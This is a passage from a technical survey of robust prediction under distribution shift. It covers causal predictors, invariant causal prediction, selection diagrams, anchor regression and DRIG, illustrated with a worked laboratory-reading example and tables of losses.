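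In one of Duchi and Namkoong's simulations, the target depends on five features, and the coefficient of the first is larger by 1 in the 5 per cent of cases where that feature exceeds 1.645, so no single linear rule fits all cases. As they enlarged the ball, the 90th percentile of the loss fell and the average loss rose slightly. In another simulation, they trained linear classifiers on 100 examples and then rotated the true decision boundary at test time. ERM had the lowest average loss when there was no rotation, and the most robust setting had the lowest when the rotation was large. In that case, the protection extended beyond subpopulations of the training data.

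These cases differ from the running example, where the training population has no minority for the opponent to enlarge. If one patient in ten had come from a laboratory with readings 2 too high, the CVaR set with $\alpha = 0.1$ would contain the distribution of those patients, and the robust risk would bound the loss in a hospital that uses only that laboratory. In the running example, every training reading has $d = 0$, so no value of $\alpha$ gives this bound.

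## Sets of arbitrary interventions and the causal predictor

A divergence ball limits how far the test distribution may move, but not in which direction. An intervention set can instead allow changes of any size to some mechanisms and none to others.

Let $S$ be the set of features that directly cause $Y$, and suppose that $Y = g(X_S, N_Y)$ with noise $N_Y$ independent of $X_S$. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}_{\text{int}}$ contains every distribution that results from changing the features' equations while keeping the equation and noise of $Y$ the same. The new equations may fix a feature at a constant, delete arrows in the causal graph or add new ones, as long as the graph has no cycles and $N_Y$ stays independent of $X_S$.

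In the running example, $X_1$ may have any distribution, and $X_2$ may be any function of $X_1$, $Y$ and fresh noise. Shifting $X_2$ by 1,000 gives a distribution in the set with a KL divergence of 500,000 from the training distribution. The set excludes the worst case of the KL ball of radius 2, because that distribution adds noise to $Y$.

Every distribution in $\mathcal{U}_{\text{int}}$ has the same conditional distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ as the training distribution. Bühlmann calls the proof trivial, because this conditional depends only on $g$ and the distribution of $N_Y$, neither of which changes. He traces the observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Conversely, $\mathcal{U}_{\text{int}}$ contains every distribution with this conditional, because we can reproduce any such distribution by drawing the causes first, then $Y$ from its own equation, then the remaining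 features.

### Why the causal predictor is optimal

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved that under squared loss the predictor

$$f_S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$$

has the smallest robust risk over this set among all continuous predictors. When $S$ contains the direct causes, $f_S$ is the causal predictor. Bühlmann states the corresponding result for linear predictors.

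Suppose first that the noise is additive, so that $Y = f(X_S) + N_Y$, where $N_Y$ has mean zero. Then $f_S = f$, and the error of the causal predictor is $N_Y$ under every member of the set, so its loss is always the variance of $N_Y$.

It remains to show that every other predictor does at least as badly somewhere. Take any member $Q$ of the set and any predictor $h$, which may use all the features. Construct a distribution $P$ that has the same joint distribution of $X_S$ and $Y$ as $Q$, and the same distribution of the remaining features, but makes the remaining features independent of $X_S$ and $Y$. This $P$ also belongs to the set, because $Y$ given $X_S$ is unchanged. Under $P$ the remaining features are pure noise. Once we fix their values, $h$ is a function of $X_S$ alone, and no function of $X_S$ has a lower squared loss than the conditional mean. Hence

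$$\mathbb{E}_P[(Y-h(X))^2] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_P[(Y-f_S(X))^2] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_Q[(Y-f_S(X))^2].$$

Such a $P$ exists for every $Q$, so the robust risk of $h$ is at least that of $f_S$.

In the running example, $P$ replaces the laboratory reading with an independent normal variable with the same variance, 3. The loss of $aX_1 + bX_2$ becomes $1 + (1-a)^2 + 3b^2$. The causal predictor has the smallest loss, 1, compared with 2 for least squares.

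The equality in the display follows from the assumption that the distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ stays the same at test time. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that nobody can test this assumption on the training data, and they doubt that any nontrivial guarantee is possible without one of this type. The inequality requires squared loss and a set that contains $P$. If every future laboratory reading will keep some link to the disease, the opponent cannot remove that link, and another predictor may have a lower robust risk. Additive noise matters less, because if the spread of the noise varies with $X_S$, the loss of $f_S$ is no longer constant but the inequality still holds for each $Q$ separately.

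The proof works for any set of features, whether or not they cause $Y$, as long as the distribution of $Y$ given those features is the same in every environment considered. If only the equation for $X_1$ can change, then $\{X_1, X_2\}$ has this property, and least squares is optimal. Covariate shift is the case in which the full set of features has it. The user therefore has to know both what causes $Y$ and which mechanisms may change.

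### Reading stable features from a graph

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced selection diagrams in 2011 to record this knowledge. A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra square nodes, called selection nodes. An arrow from a selection node to a variable means the variable's mechanism may differ arbitrarily between environments. A predictor is stable if its predictive distribution for the target does not depend on the selection nodes.

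The simplest way to get a stable predictor is to drop features until $Y$ is independent of the selection nodes given the remaining features, which we can check on the graph. In the running example, a selection node and $Y$ are both causes of $X_2$, so conditioning on $X_2$ makes them dependent. A predictor that uses $X_2$ is therefore unstable, while one that uses only $X_1$ is stable.

Dropping every unstable feature can leave a model with no features to predict from. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, consider diagnosing lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the data do not record, causes cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Prescription habits differ between hospitals, and conditioning on either feature links the diagnosis to the hospital's prescription policy,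 so the only stable choice is to use neither and predict the base rate.

Their surgery estimator keeps both features by predicting from a hypothetical distribution in which someone assigns each patient the aspirin use that the patient actually had. Pearl's notation for such an assignment is $do$. With $T$ for cancer, $C$ for chest pain and $A$ for aspirin,

$$P(T \mid C, do(A)) \;\propto\; P(T)\,P(C \mid T, A).$$

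Neither factor on the right involves the prescription policy, and we can estimate both from the training data. The general procedure has four steps.

1. Draw the causal graph and add a selection node for every mechanism that may change. This step needs domain knowledge.
2. Remove the unrecorded variables and connect the variables that share a hidden cause by a double-headed arrow. The recorded variables that selection nodes point to are the mutable ones.
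3. For each subset of the other features, write down the distribution of the target given that subset under an assignment of the mutable variables. An existing algorithm then determines whether the graph makes this distribution computable from the training distribution, and gives the formula if so.
4. Fit the terms of each formula by any regression or machine learning method, and keep the formula with the lowest loss on held-out training data.

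Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the procedure returns only stable predictors and fails only when no stable predictor of this kind exists. It succeeds whenever dropping features does, and in some cases where dropping features fails. It searches every subset of features, so each additional feature doubles the number of subsets to check.

A stable predictor doesn't always have the smallest robust risk. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the stable estimator is minimax optimal when its formula reduces to an ordinary conditional distribution given some of the features, or when the formula does not depend on the mutable variables. The aspirin formula meets neither condition, and its estimator is optimal only among predictors that carry over to every environment without adjustment.

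In practice the graph is often a guess. For hourly bicycle rentals, they drew a plausible graph in which the season changes the mechanisms for temperature, humidity and wind, and tested on seasons left out of training. The surgery estimator had a lower squared error than least squares in four of eight tests. They observe that it tends to do better than least squares where least squares does badly, but in the test where least squares had its largest error, 47.7, the surgery estimator's error was 54.8.

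### Searching for invariant residuals

When the causal graph is unknown, data from several environments can help to find the causes. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) use the invariance of the causal mechanism to test for them. Their method, invariant causal prediction, works as follows for a linear model.

1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, test whether the regression of $Y$ on that subset has the same coefficients and the same residual distribution in all environments.
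2. Discard the subsets that fail at a chosen significance level, such as 5 per cent.
3. Report the features that belong to every remaining subset.

The true set of direct causes passes its test with probability at least 95 per cent. When it passes, every feature common to all the subsets that pass is a direct cause, so the method reports a false cause at most 5 per cent of the time.

The first step requires environment labels and a valid test. The guarantee also requires that no environment changes the equation for $Y$ and that no hidden variable influences both $Y$ and its causes. The user need not know the graph or which features differ between environments. Bühlmann reports a weaker guarantee when there are hidden common causes, namely that the method finds only direct or indirect causes of $Y$. This guarantee assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data follows from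 the graph rather than from an accidental cancellation.

The method reports few false causes, but it may also find almost no true ones. Bühlmann describes an application to yeast, with 160 measurements of ordinary cells and 1,479 of cells with one gene deleted. Among 6,170 genes, the method found eight causal links, six of which matched strong effects in held-out deletions.

A cautious list of causes can also predict poorly. If all environments are identical, every subset may pass, and the method returns no causes. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore use similar tests but choose the passing subset with the lowest validation error. The table compares the two methods on the running example with unlimited data, where the first training environment is the usual one and the second has shifts of size 2.

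| Second environment | Subsets that pass | Invariant causal prediction | Lowest-error subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | all four | none | $X_1, X_2$ |
| Shift in $X_1$ | $\{X_1\}$, $\{X_1,X_2\}$ | $X_1$ | $X_1, X_2$ |
| Shift in $X_2$ | empty set, $\{X_1\}$ | none | $X_1$ |
| Shift in both | $\{X_1\}$ | $X_1$ | $X_1$ |

When only $X_1$ shifts in training, the lowest-error rule selects least squares, whose error can grow without bound if $X_2$ shifts later. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that their search can exclude only features that shift between the training environments. When only $X_2$ shifts, invariant causal prediction identifies no causal predictors, because the distribution of $Y$ is the same in both environments and the empty set therefore passes the invariance test.

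Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tested their search on the same yeast data by predicting one gene's activity after the deletion of another. In 269 cases the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target but not a cause of it, and the search made fewer severe errors than a regression on the pooled data. In 39 cases the deleted gene was a cause, and pooling already worked well. On a data set about schools, the search did no better or worse than pooling, which they attribute to small differences between the environments.

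A subset of features that passes the invariance test in training may not be invariant at test time. Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, partly address this problem with unlabelled data from the test environment. A causal discovery algorithm uses the features from all environments to rule out subsets whose relation to $Y$ would change. They still have to assume faithfulness, that the test environment does not act on $Y$ directly, and that any conditional independence involving $Y$ in training persists at test time, but the user does not need to know the graph or which variables changed.

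### Hidden common causes

So far, the noise in $Y$ has been independent of the causes of $Y$. Christiansen and colleagues drop this condition and allow a hidden variable $H$ to influence both the features and the noise $\xi$ in the model $Y = f(X) + \xi$, where $f$ is the causal function. Regressing $Y$ on its causes then no longer recovers $f$. One remedy is an instrument, an observed variable that is independent of $H$ and affects $Y$ only through the features.

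The framework also covers effects of the target. Substituting for $Y$ in the running example gives $X_2 = X_1 + N_Y + N_2$, so $N_Y$ influences both $X_2$ and $Y$, as a hidden common cause would. The causal function is still $X_1$.

For any predictor $h$ and any intervention $i$ on the features,

$$\mathbb{E}_i[(Y-h)^2] = \mathbb{E}[\xi^2] + \mathbb{E}_i[(f-h)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_i[\xi(f-h)].$$

Only the last term can be negative, so a predictor can beat $f$ only by exploiting the link between the features and the hidden noise. For least squares in training, the three terms are 1, 0.5 and −1, which sum to 0.5. An intervention that makes the features independent of $H$ removes the last term, so $f$ is then optimal. The loss of $f$ is the same under every intervention on the features, so $f$ is a minimax solution if the uncertainty set contains at least one intervention that makes them independent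 of $H$.

The causal predictor need not be the only solution. Suppose the set contains just the training distribution and the intervention $X_2 = 0$. The predictor $X_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}X_2$ then has a robust risk of 1, the same as the causal predictor, but a training loss of only 0.67. For linear predictors, Christiansen and colleagues show that the causal function is the unique solution if the interventions create unbounded variation in every direction of the feature space.

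If all the interventions preserve the link to $H$, as shifts of limited size do, a different predictor can have a lower robust risk than $f$. The root mean squared difference between the two is at most twice the standard deviation of $\xi$, because the triangle inequality bounds it by the sum of their root mean squared errors. A predictor that is optimal for one set of interventions never has a higher worst-case loss than the causal function on any subset of them. It may do worse than the causal function if the real interventions fall outside the set it was optimized for.

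Christiansen and colleagues also prove that some limit on the form of the interventions is indispensable. They ask for a predictor whose robust risk is close to the best possible in every model that fits the training distribution, and construct a case in which none exists. With unit-free noises $\varepsilon$ and an instrument $A$, let

$$H = \sigma\varepsilon_H, \qquad X = \gamma A + \varepsilon_X + H/\sigma, \qquad Y = \beta X + \varepsilon_Y + H/\sigma.$$

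The scale $\sigma$ cancels from the equations for $X$ and $Y$, so no amount of training data can reveal it. Now consider interventions that set $X = iH$ for some positive number $i$. The error of the predictor $bX$ becomes

$$\varepsilon_Y + \big(1 + (\beta - b)\,i\sigma\big)\varepsilon_H.$$

For any $b \ne \beta$, a large enough $\sigma$ makes the loss arbitrarily large. The causal choice $b = \beta$ keeps the loss fixed, so it is the only predictor with a bounded loss. If $\sigma$ were known, however, another choice of $b$ could do better. With a single known $i$, for example, $b = \beta + 1/(i\sigma)$ removes $\varepsilon_H$ altogether. The difficulty comes from interventions that create a new link of unknown strength between $X$ and $H$. If the training data determine $f$ wherever the test features may fall, generalisation becomes possible again when the interventions preserve the original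 link or when at least one of them breaks it.

All of these results assume no intervention on $H$. Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, point out that the causal predictor deteriorates quickly as the variation due to hidden common causes grows, while least squares adapts better. The same happens in the running example, where raising the variance of $N_Y$ from 1 to 9 raises the loss of the causal predictor from 1 to 9 and that of least squares from 0.5 to 2.5. This change lies outside $\mathcal{U}_{\text{int}}$. A later section covers changes to the target's own mechanism.

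### Predictions outside the training range

An intervention can also move the features to values that never occur in training. A linear model extends to such values automatically. For a nonlinear model, the causal function is optimal by the theorem, but the data determine it only where there are observations. If $X_1$ is age and all training patients are between 30 and 60, many curves fit the data equally well but disagree at age 80.

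Christiansen and colleagues show that the problem has no solution if the causal function can be any continuous function and the interventions reach a region outside the training range. For every predictor, there is then a model that fits the training distribution perfectly but gives that predictor an arbitrarily large excess risk. This holds even if the causal function is known exactly within the training range.

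Restricting the causal function restores part of the guarantee. Suppose its slope never exceeds $K$ and no test point lies further than $\delta$ from the training range. Two such functions that agree within the range differ by at most $2\delta K$ at any test point. If every intervention also breaks the link to the hidden variable, a predictor that agrees with the causal function in the training range and has the same slope limit has a robust risk within $4\delta^2K^2$ of the best possible. With $K = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, this bound is 1, as large as the causal predictor's loss in the running example.

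A stronger assumption is that the function continues as a straight line outside the range. Christiansen and colleagues make this assumption in their method NILE, which uses an instrument to fit a smooth curve inside the range and extends the curve linearly beyond it. The guarantee then covers interventions of any size, but it relies on the function actually being linear there.

### The price and the case for paying it

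In the running example, protecting against every intervention on the features doubles the training loss, from 0.5 to 1. The increase depends on how much information the discarded features contain. If the noises of $X_1$ and $Y$ have variance $\sigma^2$, the causal predictor has loss $\sigma^2$ and least squares has loss $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. For $\sigma^2 = 10$, these losses are 10 and 0.91. When all the features are effects of the target, as when a disease is predicted only from its symptoms, the causal predictor uses none of them and predicts the target's mean.

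Subbaswamy and colleagues defend this trade-off for applications such as healthcare, where failures are dangerous. A method designed for shifts up to some size gives no guarantee for larger ones, and a developer who does not know where a system will be used may have no basis for choosing the size. In the running example, any predictor with a nonzero weight on $X_2$, however small, has an infinite robust risk over $\mathcal{U}_{\text{int}}$. Developers can also train a stable predictor in one environment and use it in another without new data.

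The defence of the causal predictor also rests partly on average loss. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study environments that differ in the coefficient by which the target affects one of the features. If the coefficients vary randomly around zero, the invariant predictor has an average loss on new environments no larger than that of pooled least squares. The same holds if they vary around another value and the variation is large enough. Suppose that in the running example $X_2 = cY + N_2$, where $c$ is 1 in training but varies across future hospitals with mean 1 and variance $s^2$. Least squares then has an average loss of $0.5 + 0.5s^2$, which is higher than the causal predictor's loss of 1 when $s^2$ exceeds 1.

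When hospitals differ less than this, least squares is better on average. In a simulation based on the lung cancer example, Subbaswamy and colleagues likewise found that ordinary least squares beat both stable methods when the test environment was close to the training environments, but its error grew quickly as the test environment moved further from them. They leave the trade-off between stability and performance to future work.

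## Sets of bounded interventions: anchor regression and DRIG

The causal predictor gives up accuracy to protect against shifts of any size. A bound on the shifts lets us recover part of that accuracy. In the running example, suppose future shifts in the laboratory reading $X_2$ are independent of the noises and have a mean square of at most $s$. The loss formula from the first section then gives $aX_1 + bX_2$ the robust risk

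$$(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + (1+s)\,b^2.$$

Setting $a = 1-b$ removes the first term, and the rest is smallest at $b = 1/(2+s)$, where the robust risk is $(1+s)/(2+s)$. The solution is the least squares predictor when $s = 0$ and approaches the causal predictor as $s$ grows. For $s = 4$, the smallest bound that includes a shift of 2, the solution is $\tfrac{5}{6}X_1 + \tfrac{1}{6}X_2$, with a robust risk of 0.833.

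This predictor has loss 0.722 without a shift and 0.833 at a shift of 2. It beats least squares for every shift larger than 1 and the causal predictor for every shift smaller than $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. None of the earlier sets led to a loss below 1 in the test case. But the calculation assumes we know that $X_2$ is the variable that shifts, and by how much. Anchor regression and a later method, DRIG, estimate the directions of the shifts from differences between training environments, so the user chooses only a scale factor.

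### Anchor regression

An anchor is an observed variable $A$ that influences the system but is not influenced by it, such as the hospital or year that an example comes from. Stack the features $X$, the target $Y$ and the hidden variables $H$ in one vector $Z$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume the linear model

$$Z = BZ + MA + \varepsilon,$$

where $B$ contains the effects of the variables on each other and $M$ describes how far the anchor shifts each of them. The noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $A$, and the equations must have a unique solution. Unlike an instrument, an anchor may also act on $Y$ or on $H$ directly.

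Let $\beta$ be the coefficient vector and $P_A$ the projection that replaces a variable by its best linear prediction from $A$. Anchor regression splits the residual into a part that the anchor explains and a part that it does not, and weights the explained part by $\gamma \ge 0$:

$$\min_\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y - X^\top\beta)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y - X^\top\beta)\big)^2\big].$$

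If the anchor is an environment label, the explained part is the mean residual in each environment. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, writes the objective for this case as

$$\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(\beta) + \gamma \sum_e w_e\,\mu_e(\beta)^2,$$

where $w_e$ is the share of the data from environment $e$, and $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the mean and variance of the residual there. A hospital in which the predictions are too low on average adds to the penalty, but one in which they are merely imprecise does not.

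The main theorem of Rothenhäusler and colleagues states that this objective is exactly a robust risk. Replace $MA$ in the model by a new shift $v$, independent of the noise, and write $\mathbb{E}_v$ for the expectation under the resulting distribution. Then for every $\beta$ the objective equals

$$\sup_{v \in C^\gamma} \mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y - X^\top\beta)^2\big], \qquad C^\gamma = \big\{v : vv^\top \preceq \gamma\, M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top\big\}.$$

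Here $A \preceq B$ means that $B - A$ is positive semidefinite, so in every direction the square of the new shift is at most $\gamma$ times the mean square of the training shifts. The same result holds for random shifts, with $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]$ in place of $vv^\top$.

The proof uses the fact that the residual in a linear model is a weighted sum $w^\top(\varepsilon + MA)$, with weights $w$ that depend on $\beta$. The anchor explains the part $w^\top MA$ but not $w^\top\varepsilon$. Under a new shift $v$, the expected squared residual is $\mathbb{E}[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2] + (w^\top v)^2$, because $v$ is independent of the noise. The largest value of $(w^\top v)^2$ over $C^\gamma$ is $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(w^\top MA)^2]$, which is the penalty. Computing it does not require estimating $B$ or $M$.

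Three values of $\gamma$ give familiar estimators:

- At $\gamma = 0$, the objective ignores the explained part, as if we had regressed the anchor out of the features and the target first. The set contains no shift at all.
- At $\gamma = 1$, the two parts add up to the ordinary squared loss, so the solution is least squares on the pooled data. Pooling therefore already protects against shifts of the size seen in training.
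- As $\gamma \to \infty$, the solution approaches the instrumental variables estimator, if that estimator is unique. If the anchor is also a valid instrument, this is the causal predictor.

The estimator is no harder to compute than least squares. When the anchor is an environment label and $\gamma = 4$, one doubles each environment's mean of every variable, leaves the deviations from the means unchanged, and runs an ordinary regression.

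Suppose the training data in the running example come in equal parts from two hospitals whose laboratories shift $X_2$ by $+1$ and $-1$. The mean residuals are then $-b$ and $b$, so the penalty is $\gamma b^2$ and the objective is the robust risk above with $s = \gamma$, which gives the bounded solution. The set contains shifts in $X_2$ of size at most $\sqrt{\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 4$, it includes shifts of up to 2, twice the size of those in training.

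| $\gamma$ | Predictor | Robust risk | Loss, no shift | Loss, shift of 2 | Loss, shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\tfrac12X_1 + \tfrac12X_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | $\tfrac23X_1 + \tfrac13X_2$ | 0.667 | 0.556 | 1 | 2.333 |
| 4 | $\tfrac56X_1 + \tfrac16X_2$ | 0.833 | 0.722 | 0.833 | 1.167 |
| $\infty$ | $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The instrumental variables estimator is not unique here, because any predictor with $b = 0$ has mean residuals of zero in both hospitals. Minimising the part of the residual that the anchor does not explain then selects $a = 1$ from these predictors.

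Optimizing over a bounded set can also give a lower loss than using the causal coefficient when there is a hidden common cause. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the anchor $A$ takes the values $\pm1$, the feature is $X = A + H + \varepsilon_X$ and the target is $Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, where the hidden variable $H$ and both noise terms are standard normal. The causal coefficient is 1, pooled least squares gives 1.67, and anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ gives 1.29. If $X$ shifts by 1.8, their respective losses are about 5.0, 4.7 and 4.3.

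The scale $\gamma$ can also be interpreted without a causal model. If features, target and anchor are jointly normal, the objective equals a quantile of the expected loss given the anchor's value, roughly the 95th percentile for $\gamma = 4$.

### Shifts in the target and rare shifts

Because the anchor may act on $Y$, the set can contain shifts that the previous section had to exclude. Suppose the two hospitals have the same laboratory equation but differ in the target, with $Y = X_1 + N_Y \pm 1$. The mean residuals are then $\pm(1-b)$, the penalty is $\gamma(1-b)^2$, and the solution for $\gamma = 4$ is $\tfrac16X_1 + \tfrac56X_2$. If $Y$ shifts by 2, this predictor has loss 0.833, compared with 1.5 for least squares fitted to unshifted data and 5 for the causal predictor. As $\gamma$ grows, the predictor moves further from the causal one and approaches $X_2$ alone, because the laboratory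 reading reflects the shift in the disease and the risk factor doesn't.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example in which the shift acts on a hidden common cause. Predicting with the direct causal effect gives a larger loss than least squares or anchor regression at every shift size they plot. They conclude that a causal coefficient protects against interventions on the features but is less stable under interventions on the target or hidden variables.

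The set depends on the training shifts only through their second moment, which is a problem when large shifts are rare. In Londschien's example, 90 per cent of the data have shifts of $\pm1$ in one feature, and 10 per cent have shifts of $\pm3$ in another. Both features have a mean squared shift of 0.9. Anchor regression needs $\gamma = 10$ to cover the shifts of $\pm3$, because their square is 9, ten times the mean. The resulting set also contains shifts of $\pm3$ in the first feature, where no training shift exceeds 1 in size, and guarding against them makes the predictor less accurate in the common environments.

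He replaces the average of the squared mean residuals with their CVaR, the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of the data, so $\alpha$ must be chosen as well as $\gamma$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the set covers the rare shifts at $\gamma = 1$. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the share of the smallest environment, the set is the convex hull of the training shifts and their negatives, scaled by $\sqrt{\gamma}$.

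Londschien also shows that the noise need only be uncorrelated with the anchor, so its variance may differ between environments. The worst-case loss then averages over the noise levels seen in training, so a test hospital with unusually noisy records can have a larger loss than the bound, even if its shift lies inside the set.

### DRIG and shifts in the variance

The penalty in anchor regression depends only on differences in means between environments. Suppose that in the running example half the data come from a laboratory that works as usual and half from one that adds independent noise with mean zero and variance 2 to its readings. The mean residual is then zero in both environments for every predictor, so the penalty vanishes. For every value of $\gamma$, the result is pooled least squares, $\tfrac23X_1 + \tfrac13X_2$, even though the data clearly show that $X_2$ is the unstable feature.

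Distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), the method of Shen and colleagues, uses such differences. Write $L_e(\beta)$ for the expected squared loss in environment $e$, and let environment 0 be a reference. The objective is the reference loss plus $\gamma$ times the average excess loss in the environments:

$$L_0(\beta) + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e\,\big(L_e(\beta) - L_0(\beta)\big),$$

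with non-negative weights $\omega_e$ that sum to 1. It gives least squares on the reference environment at $\gamma = 0$ and pooled least squares at $\gamma = 1$. For the two laboratories the excess loss in the noisy one is $2b^2$ and its weight is a half, so the penalty is $\gamma b^2$. With $\gamma = 4$, DRIG returns $\tfrac56X_1 + \tfrac16X_2$, the solution that anchor regression could not find from these data.

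The underlying model is again linear. If the vector $Z_e$ lists the features and the target in environment $e$, then

$$Z_e = B Z_e + \varepsilon^e,$$

with the same matrix $B$ in every environment.

The noise $\varepsilon^e$ may have any mean and covariance, and its components may be correlated, which allows for hidden variables. An intervention is a change in the distribution of this noise and may affect the target too. Write $S_e = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^e\varepsilon^{e\top}]$ for its second moment. Shen and colleagues require a least-perturbed environment, meaning that $S_0 \preceq S_e$ for every $e$. They then prove that DRIG minimises the worst-case loss when the test noise $v$ can be anything in

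$$\Big\{v : \mathbb{E}[vv^\top] \preceq S_0 + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e (S_e - S_0)\Big\}.$$

Here $v$ is the entire noise vector at test time, not an addition to the training noise. The argument resembles the one for anchor regression. The residual is linear in the noise, so its expected square depends only on the noise's second moment, and the largest permitted second moment is the worst case for every predictor.

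The set grows in the directions in which the matrices $S_e$ exceed $S_0$. A difference in means adds one direction per environment, while a difference in covariances can add as many directions as there are variables. In anchor regression with two environments, $\gamma$ controls the strength of shifts in a space of at most two dimensions, however many features there are. DRIG protects in every direction if the second environment perturbs all variables, that is, if $S_1 - S_0$ is positive definite. Two data sets are then enough for a hundred features, at least with unlimited data. For $\gamma \ge 1$, the DRIG set contains the anchor set built from the same environments. When the environments differ only in their means and one of them has no shift, the two methods have the same objective.

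Unlike most causal assumptions, the condition on the reference environment can be checked in the data. It holds exactly when the second-moment matrix of the features and target in environment 0 is no larger than in any other environment. However, DRIG's estimate depends on the zero point of the measurements. The laboratories that shift $X_2$ by $+1$ and $-1$ have identical second moments, so the excess loss is zero and DRIG returns pooled least squares at every $\gamma$, while anchor regression succeeds. Adding an unshifted laboratory, or measuring all readings relative to the mean of one laboratory, solves the problem.

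The condition fails if every environment perturbs something different. Let one hospital add mean-zero noise of variance 2 to $X_1$, and let another add the same amount to $X_2$. Neither is less perturbed in every direction. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, manage without a reference environment. They subtract one environment's second-moment matrix of the features from the other's and make all eigenvalues of the difference positive. Their objective penalises deviations, measured by this matrix, from the coefficients at which the difference between the two losses is stationary. For the two hospitals, these coefficients solve

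$$2a + 2b = 2, \qquad 2a = 2,$$

so the solution is the causal predictor, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.

Berarducci and colleagues prove that the objective equals the worst-case loss over all distributions whose second moments stay below a bound computed from the two environments. The theorem requires only finite second moments and linear predictors, not a structural causal model. However, the set is harder to justify without a causal model, which gives a reason to believe that future distributions will satisfy the bound. In this example, making the eigenvalues positive means allowing negatively correlated shifts in $X_1$ and $X_2$, which neither hospital had.

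### Directions that never moved in training

The scale $\gamma$ can enlarge a set only in directions that the training environments contain. Return to the two hospitals of the anchor example, but let them shift $X_1$ by $+1$ and $-1$ and leave the laboratory equation alone. The shift in $X_1$ passes to $Y$ and $X_2$, so the mean residuals are $\pm(1-a-b)$ and the objective is

$$(1+\gamma)(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + b^2.$$

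Its minimum is at $a = b = 0.5$ for every $\gamma$. The robust risk is 0.5, but the set contains no shift in $X_2$, and a shift of 2 in $X_2$ raises the loss to 1.5. DRIG gives the same result if the hospitals differ in the variance of $X_1$. Shen and colleagues show that, as $\gamma \to \infty$, DRIG picks the predictor most accurate on the reference data among those whose average loss gradient across environments equals the gradient in the reference environment. Here every predictor with $a + b = 1$ meets this condition, including the causal predictor, but least squares is more accurate on the reference data.

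No other method could repair this from the same data, because the data are compatible with models in which $X_2$ is a cause of $Y$. Take

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad X_2 = X_1 + N_2', \qquad Y = \tfrac12X_1 + \tfrac12X_2 + N_Y',$$

where the new noises are independent and have variances 2 and 0.5. This model has the same joint distribution as the running example and responds to shifts in $X_1$ in the same way. But a shift of 2 in $X_2$ now raises $Y$ by 1, and least squares keeps its loss of 0.5. With a hidden common cause, the causal coefficients could even be 0 and 1. The table shows the loss at a shift of 2 in $X_2$ under each model.

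| Predictor | Causal coefficients $(1,0)$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12X_1 + \tfrac12X_2$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $\tfrac56X_1 + \tfrac16X_2$ | 0.833 | 1.167 | 3.5 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Someone who knows the graph should use the second predictor. Someone who has only the data and considers all three models possible should use least squares, because its largest loss, 1.5, is the smallest any linear predictor can achieve.

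Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, turn this reasoning into a general theory. The robust risk is partially identified if the training distributions determine only a range for it. The paper defines a predictor's worst-case robust risk as the largest value in that range across all models that fit the training data. The smallest worst-case robust risk that any predictor attains is a lower bound for every method.

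They compute it for models of the form

$$X_e = A_e + \eta, \qquad Y_e = \beta^{*\top}X_e + \xi.$$

The shift $A_e$ varies between environments and is independent of the noises. The noises $\eta$ and $\xi$ may be correlated, so the model allows hidden common causes and features that are effects of the target. One training environment has no shift, and no intervention acts on $Y$ or on a hidden variable. The training shifts span a space $\mathcal{S}$, and the data determine only $\beta^{\mathcal{S}}$, the part of the causal coefficients that lies in $\mathcal{S}$.

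Future shifts may have a second moment of up to $\gamma M_{\text{seen}} + \gamma' RR^\top$. The first term covers directions in $\mathcal{S}$, and the orthonormal columns of $R$ are the new directions. The user has to supply the new directions, the size $\gamma'$ and an upper limit $C$ on the length of $\beta^*$. Without a limit on $\beta^*$ the worst-case robust risk can be infinite, because an unseen shift could have an arbitrarily large effect on $Y$. The undetermined part of $\beta^*$ has length at most $C_{\ker} = \sqrt{C^2 - \|\beta^{\mathcal{S}}\|^2}$, and the worst-case robust risk of a predictor $\beta$ is

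$$\gamma'\big(C_{\ker} + \|R^\top\beta\|\big)^2 + \gamma\,(\beta^{\mathcal{S}}-\beta)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta^{\mathcal{S}}-\beta) + L_0(\beta).$$

The last two terms are the robust risk over the seen directions. The first term is the additional risk from the new directions. It contains $C_{\ker}$, which does not depend on the predictor, and the predictor's weight in those directions.

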